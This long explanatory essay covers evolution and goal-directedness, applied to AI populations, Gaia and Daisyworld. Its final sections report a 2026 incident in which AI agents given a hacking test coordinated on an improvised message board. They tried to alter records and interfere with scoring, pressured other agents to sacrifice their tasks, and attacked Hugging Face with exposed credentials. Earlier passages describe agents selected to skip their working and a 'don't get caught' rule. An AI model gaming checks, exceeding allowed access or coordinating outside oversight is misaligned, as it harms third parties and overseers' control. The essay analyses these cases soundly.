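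Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, applied Lewontin's conditions to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that competition between companies and between armed forces could make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. By "selfish" he meant behavior that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this, as when a lion kills a rival's cubs.

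One of Hendrycks's examples involves the rules that companies give their AI agents. An agent told "don't break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent will usually follow the law too, but it can break the law when that gives it an advantage. Hendrycks expects agents of the second kind to do better and other companies to copy them. He adds that AI generations could take minutes, so selection could act much faster than it does on animals.

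Whether the second agent does better depends on enforcement. Suppose a crime earns $100,000 and carries a fine of $500,000. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the agent gains $50,000 on average, but if it is 30%, the agent loses $50,000 on average. Hendrycks accepts that regulation and other institutions could change what selection favors, but he doubts that good designs alone would be enough, because less scrupulous developers could build systems that outcompete them.

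Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development looks more like dog breeding. Lewontin's conditions hold for dogs, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient ones, because they seldom breed dogs that bite people. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Engineers also make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from rivals, which makes the process less like evolution by small, blind steps.

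Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

A harder problem for Boudry and Friederich is that an AI system might behave well only while people are deciding whether to keep it. They answer that such a system must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. But training could produce a few such systems by chance, and, as Christiano warned, tests may reward them only for seeming nice. Boudry and Friederich could still say that this isn't Darwinian evolution unless the selfishness builds up over many generations, but the systems could cause harm either way.

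### When a market breeds language models

Darwin observed that a breeder can select only for "external and visible characters". Other traits may change along with them. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, they all had to solve the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

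Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the program chose one of the five most profitable agents, had the model reword its prompt, and gave the reworded prompt to a new agent. The agents had no memory and never learned how the market paid them.

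Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined errors, but fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens, where average output dropped from 309 tokens to 160. Wrong answers weren't rewarded in the second market, but the model calculates better when it writes out its steps, and successful prompts included instructions not to. One began, "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder.

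Inaccurate copying could also change a population without any selection. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as a general description of evolution, separates the two effects:

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is an agent's trait, *w* is its number of copies, *w̄* is the average number of copies, and Δ*z* is the average change in the trait during copying. Suppose half the agents write 300 tokens and leave one copy each, while the other half write 100 tokens and leave three. Selection, the first term, lowers the average from 200 tokens to 150. If rewording also adds 20 tokens to every copy, the second term is 20 and the average falls only to 170.

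Pilgrim and colleagues estimated the second effect by replacing two random agents in a population each round. Accuracy still rose, from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it suggests that rewording tends to make prompts more thorough. The fall in accuracy in the token market therefore probably happened despite the copying bias.

The experiment makes the comparison with domestication less reassuring, because control over reproduction did not give control over the result. It gives less support to the fear that AI systems will fight to survive, since giving short wrong answers is not resistance and the agents didn't interact with each other. The experiment also didn't test whether the population would find another way to keep its compute use low if a successful one were blocked. Researchers could test this by banning instructions to skip the working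 and checking whether another kind of low-compute prompt took over.

### Inheriting generosity or selfishness

Selection can also act on how agents treat one another. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of twelve agents play a game in which one agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice the amount. Partners never met again, but a donor could see how the recipient had recently treated someone else. After twelve rounds, the richest half survived. New agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and the process repeated for ten generations.

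Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate in three of five runs. Those three runs began with average donations of 50%, 53% and 54%, while the other two began with 44% and 47%. There may be a threshold of initial donations above which cooperation develops, but five runs are too few to locate it. With GPT-4o, the agents' final resources declined slightly over the generations in every run.

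These differences may come more from copying than from selection. In the most successful Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read. Vallinder and Hughes did not run a comparison population with random survival, so they could not rule out that Claude makes strategies more generous when it rewrites them, even without selection.

In a larger simulation, selection favored selfishness, especially in big groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to write selfish or public-spirited strategies as computer code. The code then played for 512 simulated users, who tended, though only weakly, to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. A user with the lowest possible payoff who met one with the highest copied them 73% of the time, compared with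 50% if they had earned the same.

In the first of three games, players could pay into a pot that was doubled and shared equally. In the second, at least half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third, a shared resource regrew only if players didn't take too much. The table shows the state of the population after about 2,000 rounds of copying, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

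| Game | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pot | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Group size matters partly because it changes the incentives. A player who pays 1 unit into the pot gets back 2/4 of a unit in a group of four, but only 2/64 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of public-spirited players, who then earn more than players in selfish groups and attract imitators. Compartments protect a hypercycle from parasites in much the same way.

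This supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can favor selfish behavior, but the selfish programs in this simulation served their own users at other users' expense rather than escaping human control. Willis and colleagues also assumed that users care only about payoffs and can switch assistants freely, and the strategies were fixed code, so no language model made decisions during the game.

### Copying outside the laboratory

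Commercial AI agents meet Lewontin's conditions in a minimal sense. They vary because they run on different models with different prompts and tools. Traits are inherited because developers build new versions from old ones and users copy prompts that work. Fitness differs because some products spread while others disappear. But people still do most of the choosing, so the process is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection.

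Researchers dispute how long that will last. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish creatures, and finds it a better reason for worry than the argument that almost any goal leads to power-seeking. But he thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they invoke the precautionary principle, under which a threat of serious or irreversible damage justifies cost-effective prevention even without scientific certainty.

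Regulators can't tell from that principle which systems to restrict, so *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for a measurable test of when a deployment has become able to evolve. Such a test would have to cover the whole system that copies and changes the agents, since the same model could be part of either a breeder or an ecosystem.

An agent that acts on its own behalf isn't necessarily part of an evolving population. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent had a long-term memory and a budget it had to live on. At first the agents did little except reply to messages. Their software included an instruction not to pursue goals of their own, including self-preservation. After the researchers removed this instruction and described the agents as "artificial life, living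 in the real world", the share of the agents' messages that were unprompted rose steeply. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate spontaneous change from the effect of the new description.

No agent earned enough to support itself, so the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. The first outside income was $5 from a stranger who bought one agent's book of essays. The agents differed from one another and carried their memories forward, but nobody copied the more successful ones or let the others run out of money. Whatever the agents did to keep going therefore wasn't a product of selection among them.

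Chatbot personas might come closer to wild evolution. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez described personas that talked about spirals, recursion and awakening, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some encouraged their users to post "seeds" online. These were prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in another person's chatbot. If seeds differed, produced personas like the ones they came from, and spread at different rates because of their differences, they would meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. A persona that was good at getting people to post seeds would then become more common, even if no chatbot had the goal of spreading.

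The evidence doesn't establish this. It comes largely from what users chose to publish, and some of those users may have been role-playing or writing the seeds themselves. Similar personas could also arise separately, because copies of one model tend to drift toward the same themes, as conversations between two copies of Claude did. A researcher could give seeds to some new chatbot accounts and ordinary prompts to others, then compare how often the persona appears. If it appeared more often with seeds, the researcher could then test whether the new personas wrote seeds of their own, and whether those that spread best passed on the traits that helped them spread.

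## Gaia and regulation without a regulator

Selection needs a population whose members can replace one another. Earth has only one biosphere, the sum of its living things, and it has no offspring. Yet under the Gaia hypothesis, some scientists argue that the biosphere regulates the planet's climate and air, much as a body regulates its temperature. Researchers have disputed the hypothesis for half a century, largely because it is hard to see how a single planet could have acquired this ability.

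The chemist James Lovelock and the microbiologist Lynn Margulis set out the Gaia hypothesis in 1974. They wrote that life "acquired control of the planetary environment" soon after it began (quoted in Hermida and Okasha, 2025, *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*). One reason to think so is that the sun now heats Earth about 30% more strongly than it did at first, yet there seems to have been liquid water somewhere on the surface for three or four billion years. Another is that Earth's air contains gases that would react away if living things didn't keep replacing them. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (Boyle, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which someone seals samples of Earth's air and rock in a container for 10,000 years. Chemical reactions would change both considerably, while samples from Mars would stay much the same.

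Neither fact establishes that life regulates anything. Hermida and Okasha point out that any planet that absorbs sunlight and radiates heat should settle into a steady state, with or without life. The puzzle is why Earth's state stayed suitable for life for so long.

### One planet and no offspring

The biochemist Ford Doolittle reviewed Lovelock's first book on Gaia in 1981. He argued that natural selection could have produced Gaia only if organisms that helped maintain it left more offspring than those that didn't, and he saw no reason why they would. Richard Dawkins made a similar objection in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). The planet as a whole couldn't have evolved by natural selection either, because it doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions.

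Critics also thought that cheats would undermine Gaia, much as parasites can destroy a hypercycle. Microbes that gave up some of their growth to improve the air would lose out to others that breathed the same air without giving up any growth.

Gaia's defenders replied that organisms can help the planet without sacrificing anything. Oxygen, for example, is a waste product of photosynthesis, and plants would release it whether or not anything else used it. According to *The evolution of Gaia(s)* (Lenton, 2025), the defenders came to agree that Gaia must be built mainly on such by-products. Hermida and Okasha regard that as giving up the hypothesis, since nobody disputes that life affects the planet. To save the hypothesis in this form, its defenders must explain why by-products would keep conditions stable instead of upsetting them.

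### Daisyworld

Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, offered a possible reason in the form of an imaginary planet, Daisyworld, where only black and white daisies grow. Black daisies reflect 25% of the light that reaches them, bare ground 50% and white daisies 75%. This fraction is called the albedo. Both kinds of daisy grow best at 22.5°C and stop growing at 5°C and 40°C:

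growth = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − local temperature)²

New daisies need bare ground, and existing ones die at a rate of 0.3 per unit of time:

change in a daisy's area = its area × (bare fraction of the planet × growth − 0.3)

The planet's temperature, *T*, depends on the brightness of its sun, *L*, and on the planet's average albedo, *A*. Here σ is a physical constant and *S* is the strength of normal sunlight:

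σ × (*T* + 273)⁴ = *S* × *L* × (1 − *A*)

Black daisies are warmer than the planet's average and white ones are cooler:

local temperature = *T* + 20 × (*A* − local albedo)

With normal sunlight (*L* = 1), the planet settles at 21.8°C, with black daisies on 27.1% of the ground and white ones on 40.2%. Now suppose the sun suddenly becomes 10% brighter. The temperature jumps to 29.0°C, or 34.6°C among the black daisies and 24.6°C among the white. Growth is then 0.521 for black daisies and 0.985 for white. Since 32.7% of the ground is bare, their areas change at these rates:

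- Black: 0.327 × 0.521 − 0.3 ≈ −0.13
- White: 0.327 × 0.985 − 0.3 ≈ +0.02

If we treat one unit of time as a single step, black daisies shrink to 23.6% of the ground and white ones spread to 41.1%. The planet now reflects slightly more light, so its temperature falls to 27.2°C. These changes continue until the temperature reaches 20.9°C, cooler than before the sun brightened.

The table shows where the equations settle for three levels of sunlight.

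| Sunlight (*L*) | Temperature without daisies | Temperature with daisies | Black daisies | White daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6°C | 24.6°C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 26.9°C | 21.8°C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 40.9°C | 20.1°C | 10% | 58% |

The planet cools as its sun brightens because neither kind of daisy can keep outgrowing the other. When their areas stop changing, both must be growing equally well, so one kind is as far above 22.5°C as the other is below it. Their local temperatures always differ by 10 degrees, so black daisies are at 27.5°C and white ones at 17.5°C in any sunlight that supports both. A brighter sun leaves these temperatures unchanged but increases the share of the planet covered by white daisies.

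This regulation has a limit. In the same equations, white daisies hold the planet near 31°C when sunlight is 56% above normal. With slightly more sunlight, they die out and the temperature jumps to about 62°C. They can't spread again until sunlight falls to about 22% above normal, because a few daisies can't cool a bare planet.

Daisyworld regulates its temperature, although no daisy does anything in order to regulate it. It probably meets Nagel's conditions for a goal, as a thermostat does, since changes in the daisies compensate for changes in the sun. But under Wright's account, the planet's steady temperature is not a goal. White daisies spread in bright sunlight because their own patches stay cool, and they would spread just as well if something else canceled their effect on the rest of the planet. Daisyworld also fails William James's test, because if a disease killed the white daisies,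 the black ones could not cool the planet in their place.

### Daisies that would make things worse

A common criticism is that Watson and Lovelock built the result into their assumptions. In their model, the daisies that benefit from a change in temperature are also the ones that reverse it. If white daisies instead grew best at 10°C and black ones at 35°C, a slight cooling would favor white daisies, which would cool the planet further as they spread. Boyle writes that natural selection might just as plausibly have produced this kind of runaway feedback.

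Watson and Lovelock had tried one such reversal. They added white clouds that formed only over the black daisies, so that black daisies now cooled the planet. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still kept the temperature fairly steady. Watson and Lovelock attributed this to growth slowing at both temperature extremes. Life that keeps cooling or warming the planet eventually makes it too cold or too hot for its own growth, so positive feedback gives way to negative feedback.

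This is a good reason to expect some limit, but a limit set by the hardiest organisms could be far too cold or hot for most others. Boyle adds that if such limits always worked, life could never drive itself extinct, and there would be nothing for Gaia to explain. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that random mutation and natural selection could extend the range of sunlight over which Daisyworld regulates its temperature, though the result still depends on how the model links a daisy's traits to its surroundings.

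According to *A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023), the geophysicist James Kirchner argued in 1989 that Gaia was only a metaphor, not a scientific theory. He later objected that feedback involving living things isn't inherently stabilizing, and that many biological processes that affect climate amplify changes in it. Earth's history supports this objection. The earth scientist Toby Tyrrell attributes some extreme ice ages to the first organisms that released oxygen and to the first forests.

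### A planet that keeps resetting

Lenton's answer to such failures begins with Ashby's homeostat, which kept changing its connections until it found a stable arrangement. Similarly, if living things destabilize their environment, many die out and others take their place, until some combination of life and environment lasts. Lenton and others call this "sequential selection", because one system passes through different states in turn, whereas natural selection also acts on different individuals at the same time.

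By itself, sequential selection explains how a planet might reach a stable state, but not why later states would be more stable than earlier ones. That requires something to carry over from one state to the next, such as genes that survive a collapse. Lenton compares the process to a gas molecule wandering through connected boxes of increasing size. If the boxes contain 10, 100 and 1,000 positions, and the molecule spends equal time in each position, it will be in the largest box 90% of the time. He argues that a large, diverse biosphere is like the largest box, because many different combinations of species can produce one. In the computer model Tangled Nature, populations of interacting species do tend to become larger and more diverse, and the upheavals between stable periods become rarer.

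Ashby's machine could fail as often as necessary, but a planet that loses all its life can't try again. Suppose each upheaval has a 20% chance of ending life. The chance of surviving ten of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the risk instead halves each time, from 20% to 10% and so on, the chance is about 65%. Boyle objects that sequential selection assumes the risk falls and doesn't show why it would. The models provide some support, but they are deliberately simple, and Lenton doesn't present them as proof.

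The geological record is hard to interpret as evidence for or against Gaia. Lenton cites falling extinction rates over roughly the last half-billion years in its favor. Critics cite times when ice covered most of the planet, but Gaia's advocates answer that regulation has improved since then.

### Selection by survival alone

Doolittle eventually became one of Gaia's defenders. In 2014 he proposed that differences in survival can be enough for natural selection, even without reproduction. Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets. Half are fragile, with a 50% chance of staying inhabited through each billion years, and half are sturdy, with a 90% chance. After four billion years, about 31 fragile planets and 328 sturdy ones will still have life. Sturdy planets will have gone from 50% to 91% of the inhabited planets, although none reproduced, competed or became sturdier.

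In 2018 Lenton and colleagues combined this idea with sequential selection. They suggested that a biosphere lasts longer if it happens to reach a stable state, which gives it more time to acquire other features that help it last.

Hermida and Okasha accept that survival alone can change a population in this way, and that this may count as natural selection, but they doubt that it works for a single planet. If Earth had been the only inhabited planet, its survival would not have made sturdy planets more common, because there would have been no other planets to lose. Lenton agrees that differences in survival explain why the remaining planets are sturdy, but not why any planet would tend to become sturdy.

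*Darwinizing Gaia* (Doolittle, 2025) looks for the missing population in Earth's past. All known life descends from one ancestral cell, which must have had rivals whose descendants died out. Doolittle thinks our ancestor's descendants probably outlasted the others partly because they could eat one another and exchange genes. So there was a population of competing family trees, and the one that survived is the living part of Gaia.

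That may explain why this family of organisms lasted, but it explains little about the climate. A lineage can outlast its rivals by tolerating harsh conditions, or by making conditions worse for everything else. Boyle raises a similar problem with another of Doolittle's proposals, that selection acts on chemical cycles such as the nitrogen cycle. When oxygen built up in the air about 2.4 billion years ago, cycles suited to oxygen displaced older ones. The planet became better for the organisms in the new cycles, but not necessarily for life as a whole. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) question in their title whether Gaia needs to be "Darwinized", though they think Doolittle's work has clarified what a fuller theory would require.

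### A hundred thousand planets

An inhabited planet can also look well regulated because it was lucky. Intelligent life took more than three billion years to appear on Earth, so anyone who studies the planet's history is bound to find that it stayed habitable, an effect called observer selection. Tyrrell says in *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable* that cosmologists routinely consider this effect but earth scientists almost never mention it.

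Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, tried to separate luck from feedback by simulating 100,000 planets. Each had random feedbacks, which warmed or cooled it at rates that depended on its temperature, and a random long-term trend, such as a brightening star. Tyrrell ran each planet 100 times with the same feedbacks and trend, but with a different starting temperature and different shocks, such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. A run succeeded if the temperature stayed between −10°C and 60°C for three billion years.

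Only 1.45% of runs succeeded. About 9% of the planets (8,710) succeeded at least once, but only one succeeded in all 100 of its runs. About 4,500 of the 8,710 succeeded in fewer than 10 runs (University of Southampton, 2020). If one of these planets did succeed, it would have had habitable temperatures for three billion years, and its inhabitants might well conclude that something had been keeping them safe.

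Feedback mattered too. In a separate test with milder shocks and no long-term trend, a planet with no feedback failed all 1,000 times, while one designed to return to the middle of the range always succeeded. In the main simulation, planets that succeeded on their first run had a 39% chance of succeeding on another. That figure would have been about 1.45% if only luck had mattered, and 100% if only feedback had mattered. A long habitable history is therefore good evidence that a planet has some stabilizing feedback, but not that it was bound to stay habitable.

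The 39% figure depends on Tyrrell's assumptions, including how strong the feedbacks are and how often shocks occur. His broader conclusion, that both luck and feedback matter, held in all 37 variations he tried. But the model doesn't distinguish feedback caused by life from feedback caused by geology. Some scientists think Earth's main thermostat is rock weathering, which removes carbon dioxide from the air faster when the climate is warm. Tyrrell's results fit that explanation as well as they fit Gaia.

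Other planets could provide a better test, since our existence doesn't depend on their having stayed habitable. As a star ages and brightens, the zone where a lifeless planet could have liquid water moves outward. Lenton predicts that if life tends to stabilize its planet, many planets will stay inhabited long enough to end up near the inner edge of this zone, or even closer to the star. If most biospheres die young, astronomers should find them spread evenly across the zone. If life usually began late, inhabited planets would also be found mostly near the inner edge, but this would not explain any found closer to the star, where a lifeless planet would be too hot. Finding several inhabited planets that close would be strong evidence for Gaia, provided that astronomers had located the edge correctly.

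## Mistaking cascades for intentions and intentions for cascades

People who study a planet that stayed habitable may credit it with more control than it had. People make similar mistakes about much simpler things. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short animated film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one kept mainly to geometry, and nearly all the others described people. They typically described the large triangle as a bully who chased the other two and then smashed up his own house when they escaped.

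Heider and Simmel planned every movement of the shapes in their film, so the intentions behind the movements were theirs and not the shapes'. An observer who sees an intention behind some behavior can be wrong about whose it is, as well as about whether it exists.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that attributing intentions to a system was often a sensible way to predict its behavior. An observer taking this approach, which he called the intentional stance, assumes that the system has beliefs and goals and predicts that it will do what it should to reach those goals. People who play against a chess computer take this stance because calculating its moves from the circuits would take far too long. But the assumption has to improve the predictions. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagined somebody claiming that a lectern stays put because it believes it is at the center of the civilized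 world and wants to remain there. The prediction is right, but anyone could have made it without assuming that the lectern has beliefs or goals.

The same essay describes Martians who can predict everything from physics, including each movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares. Dennett argued that they still miss something if they don't see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. This is close to William James's test. It also explains why observers so often disagree, since a record contains only the route that the system took.

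### A secret language and a social network for bots

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech described programs that learned to bargain in English. Two bots had to divide some books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each bot. The bots first imitated negotiations between people, then practiced against each other, rewarded for the value of the deal but not for good English. When both bots kept learning during practice, their wording drifted away from English, and one repeated "to me" again and again.

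Facebook's researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they let only one bot learn during practice and kept the other's language fixed. Some news reports that summer claimed instead that the bots had invented a secret language and that Facebook had shut them down in alarm. The drift in the bots' wording looks like an ordinary feedback loop. Each bot learned from the other's odd phrases, and no reward favored ordinary wording. The bots gained nothing from keeping people out of the conversation, so there is no reason to suppose they were trying to.

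The same paper contains better evidence of a goal. Some bots feigned interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so they could later give it up as a concession. The intentional stance predicts that if somebody changes which item is worthless to a bot, the bot will start feigning interest in the new one.

Moltbook, a social network that opened in early 2026, caused similar alarm. AI agents post on it, and people are only supposed to watch. Some posts seemed to describe plots by the agents, such as to communicate in private, but they were partly human work. An agent's owner could tell it what to write, and people could pose as agents and write posts themselves. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 argued that people who saw something remarkable in the posts were "reading emergence into it".

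Even a post that a model writes without help is weak evidence of a plot. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that conspire, and a forum for AI agents prompts them to write more. Better evidence would be agents that act on a plan and change it when it fails. The journalist Mathew Ingram contrasted Moltbook, which he called a "sideshow", with a message board used in July 2026 by AI agents that did take action.

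### The message board of July 2026

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began a large test of its models' hacking skills. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to work alone. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the programs were impossible to break into through the specified weakness.

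*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They report that on the evening of July 8, an agent concluded that its task was impossible, noticed signs of other agents in a service they all used to install software, and left a request for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

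The agents did not need Hugging Face's data to find the answers, because within hours of the first message, those on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it and fail them for cheating. Most of what followed was an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI's scorer did not perform. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting their answers.

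### Several routes to one aim

The agents tried several ways around the imagined check. Some tried to replace their targets with easier versions, others to alter the record of their actions, and others to interfere with the scoring. When one approach stalled, agents moved to another. James looked for this kind of behavior, and the book bots never showed it.

They also divided up the work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer wrote in its reasoning that it should delegate rather than "own everything", and it sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. These made up about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work traceable to it.

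One episode resembles the detour test described earlier, in which a system tries several routes and keeps to those that lead to the outcome. The newcomer sent agents to check whether Hugging Face's computers were connected to the programs it was supposed to break into. They found no connection, and the newcomer then seemed to abandon the attack. This is consistent with an agent that was pursuing its test and treating Hugging Face only as a means. But its record ends soon afterward, so it may have run out of budget instead.

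The most striking evidence is that some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Some experiments could make an agent fail its test but would give the others useful information. Recruiting agents looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One volunteer had to accept "permadeath". Another agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated and then decided that sacrifice was "rational".

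These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. The agent with the large budget had already obtained its answer by cheating, and believed that the scorer would fail it anyway. Suppose such an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and that giving it up would raise the chances of 200 others by one percentage point each. The group gains two passes on average and loses 0.05. An agent would make this sacrifice if it valued another agent's success at least a fortieth as much as its own (0.05 ÷ 2). An agent with an 80% chance of passing would have to value another's success at least two-fifths as much as its own.

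At least one agent proposed a risky experiment that others carried out, then withdrew when its own turn came because it judged the danger to its task too great. The agents' concern for the group affected what many of them did, but it didn't always outweigh their concern for their own tasks.

Wijk and colleagues mention a simpler explanation for some of the cooperation. A researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. An agent trained this way might follow an assignment on the board much as it would one from its user. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

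### A sudden rush and a sudden stop

The attack on Hugging Face also looks like a cascade. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and a second agent confirmed that it worked. The share of agents on the board that took part then rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%, as hundreds stopped their other work to join.

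The 90% figure covers only the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. At least 480 of them took part, some only briefly, which leaves at most about 220 participants among the other 660 or so agents. Many of those others may have stopped running before the attack began.

Few agents joined because somebody had told them to. The investigators used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives.

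| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

A rush like this can happen in two ways. The agents may have reacted separately to the same good news, as people in a park all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Most ran on copies of one model and had similar problems, so they could be expected to reach similar conclusions. The rush may also have been a cascade, in which each agent that joins makes the next more likely to join, as in Baumann and Starnini's simulated networks.

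There is some evidence that the agents influenced each other. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but that its peers were doing it, so it should continue. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident*, OpenAI's report found that the board made some agents more likely to take risks. To measure the effect, a researcher could show the same discovery to new agents on a copy of the board, telling some that five others had joined the attack and some that 500 had. If equal numbers joined in both cases, the agents' separate responses to the discovery would be enough to explain their behavior.

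The growth of the board itself doesn't look like a runaway loop. In its first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. In the next three, only 23 more agents joined and the total rose by 765 messages. Much of the later growth came after OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11.

The attack shrank almost as abruptly as it had grown. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that the analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think something outside the board probably ended these runs. The attack had also produced little that helped fool the scorer. Activity had already dropped a good deal by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

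This decline is weak evidence that a cascade was dying out, because any group would do less after losing so many members, and a group with a goal would also abandon a method that wasn't working. The agents' later activity is more informative. By July 13 another agent had filled the empty coordinating role, and the remaining agents had switched targets, going back to attacking the software service inside OpenAI, where they obtained administrator credentials.

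### Whose goal was it?

Each agent had its own task of passing its test. Many also came to share the goal of a general method for fooling the scorer, which would help them all. Neither the individual tasks nor the shared goal has to be a goal of the group as a whole. Critch's walkers share the goal of getting to a restaurant because each of them is hungry, and an observer can explain their route without assuming that the group has a goal of its own.

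Accounts of the shared goal differ in detail. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents wanted solutions stored on its servers. METR emphasized curiosity about the scorer. OpenAI reported that most agents already had the correct answer and were trying to satisfy a requirement that nobody checked, which it called "a failed metagame". All three accounts describe what the agents wanted for the sake of their tests.

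A goal that belonged only to the collective would be an outcome that the agents kept producing together although none of them was aiming for it. The desire to strengthen the "collective" doesn't qualify, because it appears in the reasoning of individual agents. The repeated return of the message board is a better candidate. OpenAI's agents had used improvised boards during training since May. In early July, after their activity caused an outage, OpenAI replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. Two days later there was a new board. Shivam writes in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that the agents "found another route".

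The agents that built the new board were new runs, not the ones that had lost the old board, and they had no messages left to read. Agents in the July test started two boards about five hours apart, and the agent that founded the more popular one didn't know about the other. Later, two agents seem to have separately invented personal mailboxes. Copies of one model apparently tend to invent the same things when they are given impossible tasks and a shared service. The return of the board therefore resembles an attractor, or one of Critch's robust processes, more than a plan that survived an interruption, as Romeo's does when he climbs the wall.

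*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) supports this. Half of the agents in the replication had tasks they couldn't finish, and one configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. This reproduced the first step of the incident, in which agents asked for help on a channel that nobody had assigned to them, though the step was easier than in July, when the agents had to create the channel first.

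Training may still connect one board with the next. If agents that used boards in May did better on their tasks, training could have strengthened their tendency to look for other agents. That tendency would then exist partly because of what it achieves, as Wright's account of goals requires. Nobody outside OpenAI has published evidence that this happened.

An experiment could distinguish a goal the agents share from a goal of the collective. Researchers could rerun the test and tell the agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the answer. If the agents wanted to pass, nearly all of them should submit their answers and leave. If the board kept recruiting members and gaining access to other computers, the agents' desire to pass their tests could no longer explain it. The formal test for collective agents relies on changes like this.

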